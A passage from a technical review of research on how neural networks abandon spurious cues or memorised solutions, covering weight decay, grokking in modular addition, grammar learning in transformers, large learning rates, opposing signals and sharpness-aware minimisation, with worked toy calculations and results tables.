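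The ResNet-18 results are the best evidence for the theory, since accuracy peaked at intermediate weight decay. With batch normalisation, the peak was only 3 to 4 points high, and the preprint's run count implies one run per setting. For comparison, four runs of the small network had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Without normalisation, the peak was 10 to 20 points high, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

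Even a real peak could have another cause, since moderate weight decay often improves accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison therefore needs networks trained at each λ with uninformative borders. Accuracy without borders also does not measure whether a network would follow a misleading border, as the fine-tuning experiments by Lubana and colleagues showed.

Another result is evidence against treating a falling norm as a sign of unlearning. With group normalisation, which rescales activations within each image instead of across a batch, the squared norm fell by 67% from its peak, almost the same as with batch normalisation, but accuracy on images without borders was 50.5%, well below that of the network with no normalisation. Truong and Truong conclude that a shrinking norm is necessary for the transition but not sufficient.

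The other two datasets test the theory less directly. The CelebA task was to recognise smiling, with blond hair as the cue, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used a hair-colour task. Worst-group accuracy was within about 3 points of the average at every λ, so there was little reliance for weight decay to remove. On Waterbirds, the small network started from random weights. Other researchers have found that networks without pretraining hardly learn to recognise the birds, and a network cannot switch to a core feature it has not learned.

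Truong and Truong explain these failures with a condition they call clean norm separation. It requires a quantity that tracks the norm and drops sharply from 1 to 0 as the network moves from the cue to the core feature. The condition is difficult to use for prediction because any dataset without a sharp transition automatically fails it.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof of the delay law shows only how long the weights take to shrink. It assumes that the training loss has zero gradient while the network uses the cue, although cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero at finite weights. Under this assumption, decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, which in the two-weight classifier would lower c and s together and leave relative reliance unchanged. In a larger network, the shrinking margins would soon produce a loss gradient again. Whether the network then moves towards the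 core feature or rebuilds its use of the cue depends on that gradient, which the proof does not include.

The preprint also contradicts itself about which solution has the larger norm. Its definition gives the shortcut the larger norm, as the delay law requires. But to explain why training finds the shortcut first, it says that the shortcut has the smaller norm and is therefore closer to the small starting weights. It repeats this in a conjecture about large language models. If the shortcut had the smaller norm, ln(V_cue/V_core) would be negative, and so would the delay given by the law.

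The experiments are inconclusive. The preprint cites norm ratios of 3 on CelebA and 37 on CIFAR-10 as support for the first ordering. In its results section, however, 37 is the ratio on CelebA between networks trained at λ = 0.001 and λ = 1.0. Stronger decay would produce smaller weights whichever feature the networks used, so this ratio does not show whether the cue or the core feature requires a larger weight norm.

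### The cheaper solution decides the direction

The mechanism can work when the core feature needs a smaller weight norm than the cue. Suppose the core input in the two-weight classifier is ten times as large as the cue input, so a small core weight makes a large contribution. At ρ = 0.95, relative reliance settles at about 0.009 whether λ is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. If the cue had somehow gained a contribution of 1.47 beforehand, training at λ = 0.01 would reduce it to about 0.06 within several multiples of 1/λ, much as Truong and Truong propose.

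If the cue input is ten times as large instead, relative reliance settles at 0.33 for λ = 0.001, 0.61 for λ = 0.01 and 2.7 for λ = 0.1. The same penalty now makes the classifier rely more on the cue, because the core feature needs a larger weight than the cue to contribute the same amount.

In image and language networks, the weight penalty for each solution also depends on pretraining and on how easily the network can memorise exceptions. Mild weight decay may penalise memorisation enough that the network uses the core feature to fit the minority examples instead, which could explain the gains on CelebA and in ResNet-18. Under strong decay, relying on the cue and misclassifying the minority examples can lower the weight penalty by more than it raises the training loss, as it did in standard training on Waterbirds.

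None of these experiments separately measured how large the weights must be to use the core feature and to use the cue. One could train one network on data where only the core feature predicts the label and another on data where only the cue does, then compare their weight norms at equal margins. The networks would have to omit batch normalisation, which lets the weights shrink without changing the output.

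## Modular addition, grammar and image statistics: early solutions that are replaced

The clearest evidence that training can remove an early solution comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. These networks first memorise a table of answers rather than rely on a spurious cue, but researchers can follow the removal of this early solution closely because they know what replaces it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, including BERT, and their attention layers move information between positions in the input. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for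 40,000 passes, with weight decay of λ = 1, and tested it on the rest.

Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The network had already classified every training pair correctly for thousands of passes, so training errors cannot explain the change.

### The algorithm that replaces the table

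Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds.

1. It turns each number into sines and cosines at a few key frequencies, which amounts to placing the number on several circles.
2. It combines these with trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the sum's angle.
3. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the key frequencies k. The answer with the highest total wins.

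The key frequencies in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, which makes a + b − c equal to 113 and every cosine equal to 1. If the frequencies have equal weight, the cosines add up to 5 for 37 and −1.97 for the neighbouring answer, 38.

Because this algorithm uses so few frequencies, the researchers could remove it from the network, or remove everything else, and measure the loss.

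| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry them | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the algorithm. Removing everything except the algorithm lowered the loss, which means that a small remainder was still present and raising the loss slightly.

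### Formation and cleanup

The same ablations show how the network changed during training. Restricted loss is the loss when the output contains only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those frequencies, so it measures how well the rest of the network, mainly the memorised table, fits the training pairs.

| Phase | Passes | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
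|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The algorithm formed well before test accuracy rose, but until cleanup the table's outputs on new pairs outweighed the algorithm's. The sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. Excluded loss had already risen during circuit formation, so the network had largely stopped relying on the table for its training pairs before cleanup began. Cleanup then removed what still interfered with the algorithm on new pairs.

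*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases for other mathematical operations. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that the structure of the algorithm can be present even in networks that never generalise. Some networks scored only 0.40%, but idealised versions built from the wave patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. A solution, like a cue, can therefore be recovered from a network that hardly uses it.

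In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation never improved in test accuracy, and their excluded loss did not increase. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data.

*Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the delay before generalisation should be proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. But in its tests on modular addition, very strong decay disrupted training, and with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than predicted. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) similarly found that the share of runs that generalise late first rises and then falls as weight decay increases. It measured every rate over at least ten runs, and three other effects that had looked clear in single runs disappeared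 in repeat runs.

### Why weight decay removes the table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by differences in efficiency, where a more efficient solution produces the same output with a smaller weight norm. On their account, grokking requires an algorithm that works on new inputs, is more efficient than the table, and takes longer to learn. In their simulation, there was no delay when the algorithm was learned as quickly as the table, and the algorithm never took over when it was less efficient.

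Suppose that on every training pair the algorithm adds g to the score of the correct answer and the table adds m. The training loss depends only on g + m, so only weight decay affects how they split that total.

The weight penalty depends on the number of layers. Multiplying every weight in a simple network of κ layers by 2 multiplies its output by 2^κ. A solution that needs norm P to contribute 1 therefore needs norm P · w^(1/κ) to contribute w. If the algorithm has P = 1 and the table has P = 2, the total penalty is proportional to

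g^(2/κ) + 4m^(2/κ).

The table gives this penalty for a total output of 9. Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation, although 1.2 is not a whole number of layers.

| Algorithm's contribution g | Table's contribution m | Penalty at κ = 1.2 | Penalty at κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9 |

The optimal arrangement keeps a small contribution from the table at κ = 1.2 but drops the table at κ = 2. Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is below 2, each solution's optimal contribution is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which gives a ratio of 8 to 1 in this example at κ = 1.2 and 4 to 1 at κ = 1. They also prove that when κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient solution contributes.

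Below κ = 2, each extra unit of output adds more to the weight-decay penalty than the one before, so even an inefficient solution's first unit adds little. At κ = 2, every unit from a given solution adds the same amount. The two-weight classifier has κ = 1, which helps explain why weight decay never removed its reliance on the cue.

### Less data reverses the change

The table must store another answer for almost every new training pair, but the algorithm already covers new pairs. More data should therefore make the table less efficient without changing the algorithm's efficiency. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough correct data for the algorithm to produce nearly all the output. As the amount of data increased, the networks trained on random labels needed a larger norm to reach a given score, but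 the others did not.

This implies a critical amount of data below which the table has the smaller weight penalty. A network that has already learned the algorithm should then go back to memorising if most of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs per size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on the smallest subsets test accuracy collapsed to near zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. Final test accuracy was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because λ multiplies both penalties equally.

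This is strong evidence for the efficiency account, because the networks saw no new examples in the second stage and the algorithm already fitted every remaining example. It also shows that networks can lose the general solution after learning it.

The theory is less accurate near the critical size. Because the transformer has several layers of weights, the simple rule predicts that one solution should completely displace the other. Instead, the measured ratio between the two solutions' outputs changed smoothly with the amount of data, and some runs settled at intermediate test accuracy. The outcome also depended on the starting point. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, while those that started with the algorithm kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

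Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, which their account does not cover. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses such cases in a simple model with a planted core feature. Leftover weights on irrelevant inputs can delay or prevent good test accuracy, even when the model's weight on the core feature is almost right.

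### A cue stays cheap

A memorised table fits every training example, whereas a spurious cue gives the wrong answer on minority examples. The table also needs more weight as the dataset grows. With a cue such as one bit or the colour of a background, the network needs extra weight only for minority examples, and only if it memorises them instead of using the core feature.

We can put the cue into the same calculation. Suppose a network with one hidden layer (κ = 2) holds the core feature and the cue in separate neurons. Let r be the cue's squared norm divided by the core feature's squared norm for the same output. If the network uses only the core feature, every example has the same margin, so the total pull on the cue is 2ρ − 1 times the pull on the core feature, as at the start of training in the two-weight classifier. At κ = 2, weight decay resists each contribution with a constant force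 proportional to its squared norm. The cue therefore stays at zero if

r ≥ 2ρ − 1.

At ρ = 0.95, weight decay removes the cue completely if the cue costs at least 90% as much as the core feature. When the cue is cheaper than that and λ is small, its best contribution is about

½ · ln[ρ(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))].

This is 0.92 at r = 0.5 and 1.37 at r = 0.1, close to the 1.47 in the two-weight classifier without decay. Collecting more data at the same ρ doesn't change r, so there is no equivalent of the critical dataset size. The norm-hierarchy proposal of Truong and Truong likewise applies only when the cue requires a larger weight norm than the core feature. A cue that requires a smaller norm can persist in its own neurons, as it did in the parity networks.

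*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment that planted a cue in a task of this kind. Each input is a list of five numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether their sum is odd or even, and the cue is whether the largest number is odd or even. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers for 15,000 passes on 16,384 examples, then tested them on lists where the cue was always wrong. The table shows the share of 30 runs, with λ = 0.1, that reached 100% on this test at any of the checks made every 100 passes. Attention heads are the units that work in parallel within an attention layer.

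| Network | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A reliable cue tended to prevent the one-layer networks from learning to follow the sum. At ρ = 0.7 and above, they still followed the cue almost every time at the end of training. Most of the largest networks, however, learned to follow the sum at ρ = 0.9, and none of them did when the cue was uninformative.

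Chou and Hoang suggest that once the network has learned the cue, majority examples produce almost no gradient, so minority examples drive the change. At ρ = 0.9, the gradient from minority examples was about 17 times as large as the gradient from majority examples in the largest networks. But the ratio was still about 9 in the smallest networks, which never stopped relying on the cue, so a large ratio is not enough to make a network stop. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

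The failures at ρ = 0.5 also need a separate explanation, since the cue was uncorrelated with the answer there. Those networks had not learned to add up the odd numbers. A predictive cue may help because the network learns from it to tell odd from even, which it also needs to do for the sum, much as learning the first bit of a staircase function helps with the rest. Results from another version of the task, which used remainders after division by 3 and the first number as the cue, are consistent with this. The largest networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the cue was right 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right half the time, but never when it was right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

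With stronger weight decay, networks that had stopped following the cue were more likely to return to it. At λ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.9, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached 100%, but 15 of them later went back to following the cue almost completely. This is the opposite of the cleanup in modular addition. It would make sense if computing the largest number's parity takes a smaller weight norm than computing the parity of all five, but Chou and Hoang did not compare the two norms.

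### From word order to sentence structure

Transformers that learn grammar can also change rules late in training. In one task, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A word-order rule that moves the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

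Both rules always give the same answer on the training questions, so if we treat the word-order rule as a cue, ρ is 1 and these questions include no minority examples. A network that follows either rule scores 100% on similar sentences, but one that follows the word-order rule scores 0% on test sentences where the rules differ.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) concluded that transformers learn the word-order rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute such results partly to stopping training too soon. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten runs at each depth. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions was below 40% when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, but approached 90% by the end of training. On a second task, changing verbs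 from past to present tense, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

Not every run changed. Murty and colleagues found that most runs with networks of intermediate depth exceeded 80% on the test sentences at some point, but few or none did with the shallowest and deepest networks.

Two of their measurements make this change look different from the cleanup in modular addition. The weight norm grew throughout training at every depth, rather than falling as the networks learned the new rule. When they approximated each network's computation with a tree, the trees came close to correct grammar even for networks that failed the test. Those networks had some of the right structure but did not use it to form questions.

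The networks also learned to copy statements, and Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) point out in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that some of these statements supported the hierarchical rule. These statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example, so a network had to track which verb belonged to which subject to predict the next word. When the researchers removed them from the copying task, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement was of this kind, the networks strongly favoured the rule. A network can therefore stop relying on a cue that has no exceptions in one task if another task rewards the core feature.

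With mixed data, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Qin and colleagues combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements in five different mixtures and trained 50 networks on each. They measured stability by checking test accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. Stable runs always ended at 100% or 0% test accuracy, while others kept moving between the two rules, even though their training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also describes two separate clusters of outcomes on this task, based on 80 runs per setting.

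These results make counts based on a single high score less reliable, because a run that exceeds 80% once may fall back later. Even a stable score of 100% does not show that the word-order rule has gone. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) removed attention heads from trained networks and found subnetworks corresponding to each of the two rules. A network can therefore answer according to the hierarchical rule while parts of it still implement the word-order rule.

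### Simple statistics in photographs

Image networks also learn simple patterns first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks initially classify photographs by low-order statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The networks only later use higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

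Two papers seem to disagree about what then happens to the simple patterns. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) argues that the network retains the simpler function it learned first. Its evidence comes from extending an analysis of linear classifiers to small convolutional networks, and measuring how much of a large network's information about the label a simpler model can explain. This amount is the large network's information about the label minus the part that remains once the simpler model's prediction is known. It rose early in training and then stayed flat.

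*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests networks on artificial images that match only the low-order statistics of each class of photographs. The networks classify these images well early in training and then get worse. The paper also suggests why networks learn low-order statistics first. If we write the average loss as a series in the statistics of the inputs, the term of order n is divided by n!, so the higher-order terms have little influence at the start.

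Both results can be true of the same network, because the tests use different images. In real photographs, low-order statistics and shapes usually favour the same label, so a network that switched entirely from colours to shapes would still correctly classify most of the photographs it had got right by colour. If a network labels every photograph correctly, the 2019 measure equals the simpler model's information about the label, however the network reaches its answers. A flat curve therefore shows that the network kept its correct answers, but it may have changed its method.

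The artificial images separate the statistics from the shapes, but accuracy on them does not measure reliance on the statistics either, because it can fall while that reliance stays the same. Suppose there are two classes and the low-order statistics always contribute 1.5 towards the correct one. On artificial images without recognisable shapes, the rest of the network adds a normally distributed random amount with mean zero. If training increases the standard deviation of that amount from 0.5 to 3, accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 69%, although the low-order statistics still contribute 1.5. Measuring their contribution would require altering the low-order statistics of a real photograph while keeping its shapes intact, and recording how much the output changes.

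## Large learning rates, gradient noise and sharpness-aware minimisation

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data almost perfectly, and weight decay favours those with small weights. The optimiser can also favour some settings without any penalty term, because large steps make others unstable.

Suppose a single weight is a distance x from a minimum where the loss is ½kx², so k is the curvature, or sharpness, of the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηk)x. If k is greater than 2/η, each step lands further away on the opposite side, so the weight cannot settle there. This limit on k is 2,000 when η = 0.001 and 20 when η = 0.1.

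Small batches add random variation, known as gradient noise, to the training steps. If 2.5% of the training examples are minority examples, a batch of 100 contains none of them about 8% of the time, and every example in that batch favours the cue. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) finds that training with random noise in the labels implicitly prefers flat minima, with a strength proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that test accuracy on small pictures of clothing was similar at different batch sizes when this ratio stayed the same.

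A flat minimum can still rely on the cue. In the two-weight classifier at ρ = 0.95, a single step with η = 100 takes the core weight to 50 and the cue weight to 45, a relative reliance of 0.9. Small steps over the same training time give 0.41 instead. After the large step, the loss is saturated, so relative reliance stays near 0.9 for a very long time. If large steps help in image networks, it must be because of something this classifier lacks, such as hidden layers.

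### Accuracy at different learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate on several datasets with a known spurious cue. They trained most of the networks at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data where the cue was unrelated to the label.

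The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each range of learning rates, averaged over at least three runs. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but the lowest and highest accuracies may not have occurred at the lowest and highest learning rates in each range.

| Core feature and cue | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and its colour | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
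| Digit and its colour | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digit and its colour | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digit and a brighter digit beside it | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Object in a photograph and an added digit | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Object in a photograph and type of image corruption | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Parity of a long and a short group of bits | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |

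The cue matched the label in 97.5% of training examples in the first four rows and 90% in the other rows. Barsbey and colleagues excluded learning rates that made training diverge or test accuracy collapse, so higher rates help only up to a point.

On coloured digits, the learning rate mattered much more for the ResNets than for the fully connected network. This may be because a large network can more easily memorise the minority examples and so keep using the cue when the learning rate is low.

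Training accuracy was the same at every learning rate in the table, but the loss may have differed, and in the two-weight classifier the loss affects how much the model relies on the cue relative to the core feature. Barsbey and colleagues provide a check on coloured digits, where they continued training until the loss was below 0.00001. High learning rates still had an advantage, and test accuracy hardly changed after the networks first fitted every training example.

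Like worst-group accuracy, these scores don't show whether a network relies less on the cue or has learned the core feature better. *The Silent Helper* reports that higher learning rates and smaller batches also improve worst-group accuracy, and that better overall generalisation does not fully explain the gain.

The evidence from pretrained networks is weaker. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% for a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Its training accuracy did not reach 100%, and the paper describes gender as the label and hair colour as the cue, the reverse of the usual task.

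### Learning rate compared with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings for a ResNet-18. The table shows the network's highest accuracy with each setting. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the network classifies poorly, and ASAM is a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation.

| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Photograph with digit | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
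| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Among the single settings, the learning rate did best on two of the three datasets, each by less than half a point. Part of the paper's case for large learning rates is that they also produce networks that stay accurate after many neurons are removed.

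Raising the momentum and reducing the batch size both effectively increase the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which may explain their similar results. Momentum carries part of each earlier step into later ones, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.99 makes each gradient count about 90 times as much in total. Reducing the batch size from 100 to 3, apparently the range used here, makes the ratio about 33 times as large.

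### How confident mistakes could weaken the cue

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates make a network confidently wrong on minority examples. Early in training the network follows the cue, and large steps quickly increase the size of its scores. The minority examples then dominate the loss, which pushes the network to stop following the cue.

For example, suppose there are two classes, ρ is 0.9, and the cue contributes 2 to every score while the core feature contributes nothing. Majority examples have margin 2 and minority examples −2, so the minority accounts for 65% of the total loss. If the cue's contribution doubles to 4, that share rises to 96%.

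The gradient changes less, because no example's pull can exceed 1. When the cue's contribution is 2, the majority pulls it up with a total strength of 0.107 and the minority pulls it down with a slightly smaller 0.088. At 4, the minority pulls about six times as strongly as the majority. The two sides balance at 2.2, as in the XOR network. With small steps, the cue's contribution stops there, but a large step can overshoot and cause a strong correction, and the explanation depends on this overshoot.

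The experiments provide some support for this. Final test accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples at any point in training. But the learning rate could affect both without one causing the other.

The paper also proves that, as scores grow, gradients on a cue subnetwork become much larger than those on a core subnetwork. The proof assumes that the core subnetwork already has a stable decision rule, so minority examples no longer change it. This resembles a network that has already learned the core feature, but the assumption itself removes most of the gradient on the core subnetwork.

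Puli and colleagues had suggested instead that high learning rates make margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on the two-digit images, where the average majority loss was 0.95% of the average minority loss at a low learning rate but only 0.00074% at a high one. On coloured digits, the ratio barely changed, from 0.39% to 0.34%. More equal margins therefore cannot be the general reason for the improvement.

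### The effect comes early in training

Barsbey and colleagues compared networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 to see whether a high rate prevents a network from learning the cue or weakens its reliance on the cue afterwards. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output. On coloured digits, the network with the higher rate used the colour early in training and relied on it less later. This is evidence that the high rate weakened the network's reliance on a cue it had already learned.

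However, the removal seems to happen early. Training runs on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.001 at different times. Dropping the rate at step 1,000, after two passes through the data, still gave almost all the benefit. On coloured digits, high initial rates also kept their advantage when the rate was cut tenfold after 1,000 steps.

Neither schedule tests whether a high rate can remove a cue once the network has fully learned the core feature. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us* also suggests that the early phase matters. In its experiments, networks that started at a suitable high rate learned a sparse set of features relevant to the task, while too low a starting rate pushed them towards learning all the features at once. This is mainly evidence about which features a network acquires.

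### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, studied features that large steps seem to weaken after the network has learned them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and looked for the images whose loss changed most at each step. Many of these images fell into paired groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

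A blue sky makes the label "plane" more likely, so the network learns to use it. Strengthening the connection from sky to "plane" lowers the loss on blue-sky images of planes but raises it on blue-sky images of anything else.

1. The network finds a balance between the two groups, while training makes its output more sensitive to the sky.
2. The curvature in this direction passes the stability limit, and each step overshoots the balance.
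3. The predicted probability of "plane" alternates between high and low on images with sky.
4. The group with the higher loss produces the larger gradient, which pushes the network to use the sky less.

To test this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a solid sky-blue image. The size of its internal response, measured as the norm of its features, first grew rapidly and then slowly declined while the predictions oscillated. In another network, trained with a very small learning rate, the predictions did not oscillate and the response kept growing.

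This is more direct evidence of later weakening than a comparison of final accuracies, but a smaller internal response does not necessarily mean less reliance. For example, suppose a chain of two weights has loss ½(uh − 1)², where h is the strength of the internal response to the cue, u is the output weight, and uh is the cue's contribution to the output. Starting from h = 2.2 and u = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent at first overshoots by increasing amounts, then settles at h ≈ 1.59 and u ≈ 0.63. The response has shrunk by 28%, but the cue's contribution has fallen only from 1.1 to 1, the value that minimises the loss.

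Oscillation in this example only moves weight from one layer to the other. A real network could meanwhile come to rely more on the core feature, which would reduce the cue's optimal contribution. Testing this would require changing the sky in a photograph of a plane and measuring the change in output.

Rosenfeld and Risteski describe the link to spurious correlations as a possibility. Their proof covers a linear network with one hidden layer, up to the point where oscillation starts, and does not include a feature that, like the sky, partly predicts the label. They also note that methods that reduce oscillation sometimes improve generalisation.

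The observed decline occurred under full-batch training, so gradient noise cannot have caused it. Yet *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that full-batch gradient descent does not protect against shortcuts as well as small-batch training does. Both findings can be true if oscillation shrinks the internal response to a cue while reducing the network's reliance on that cue requires noisy batches, but neither paper shows that this is the case.

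### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions by computing its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. With w for the weights, L for the loss and ε for the distance to that point, each update is

w̃ = w + ε · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η · ∇L(w̃).

Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a distance ε uphill on the loss, then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights. At a sharp minimum, even a short move uphill leads to a large gradient, so the update tends to push the weights out of the minimum.

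In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether SAM helps networks learn more than one feature. They refitted the final layer to predict each feature in turn, using data where the two features were uncorrelated. The table shows error rates after refitting, in percent, with standard deviations over four runs.

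| Core feature and cue | Core: ordinary training | Core: SAM | Cue: ordinary training | Cue: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: hair colour and gender | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds: bird and background | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| Vehicle and digit | 12.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.03 |
| Clothing and digit | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 4.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |

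SAM made the core feature easier to decode in all four datasets, although the difference for clothing was small compared with the variation between runs. It also made the cue easier to decode in three of them. In CelebA, the error for gender fell more than the error for hair colour. These networks learned better representations of both features, so refitting the final layer can produce a better classifier. The results do not show that the original final layer relied less on the cue.

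Springer and colleagues call the feature with the lower error after ordinary training "easy" and the other "hard". By this definition, the core feature is easy and the cue is hard in CelebA and Waterbirds. Helping a network learn the hard feature therefore does not always help it learn the core feature.

### How SAM changes the weight of examples

To explain these gains, Springer and colleagues built a task with an easy linear feature and a hard feature, two interlocking spirals. Either feature alone is enough to predict the label every time. The network computes them separately, and its final layer adds them with weights v_easy and v_hard. They used a simpler version of SAM in which the step that increases the loss changes only the final layer.

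With ordinary training, the network learned the easy feature well and the spiral poorly. With SAM, its representation of the spiral improved as ε increased. SAM's uphill step lowers v_easy relative to v_hard, which changes the gradient in two ways.

SAM's first effect is to change how much each example counts. The table uses a batch of three examples, with both final weights, v_easy and v_hard, starting at 1. A positive feature value favours the correct label. With ε = 0.5, SAM temporarily changes v_easy to 0.51 and v_hard to 0.92. The table gives each example's pull on the weights before and after this change.

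| Example | Easy feature | Hard feature | Original pull | Pull with SAM | Original share | Share with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fit | 3 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.080 | 6% | 12% |
| Only the easy feature fits | 3 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.355 | 37% | 53% |
| The easy feature fits weakly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.236 | 57% | 35% |

For the second example, the margin falls from 2 to 0.60, and the example's share of the total rises from 37% to 53%. The network can fit this example with the easy feature alone, but SAM strengthens the training signal to improve the hard feature. Examples that the easy feature fits poorly receive a smaller share. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in CelebA and Waterbirds when they used probes to estimate each feature's contribution.

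The other effect acts on the hidden layers, where a feature's final weight multiplies the gradient that trains the feature. In the example, this multiplier falls to 0.51 for the easy feature but only to 0.92 for the hard one, so the hard feature learns faster relative to the easy one. In the spiral task, each effect alone improved the hard feature, and the two together matched the result from SAM.

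In the toy experiment, SAM improved learning of the hard feature, but the ratio of the learned final-layer weights, v_hard to v_easy, stayed almost constant as ε increased. SAM changes this ratio only at the temporary point where it computes the gradient.

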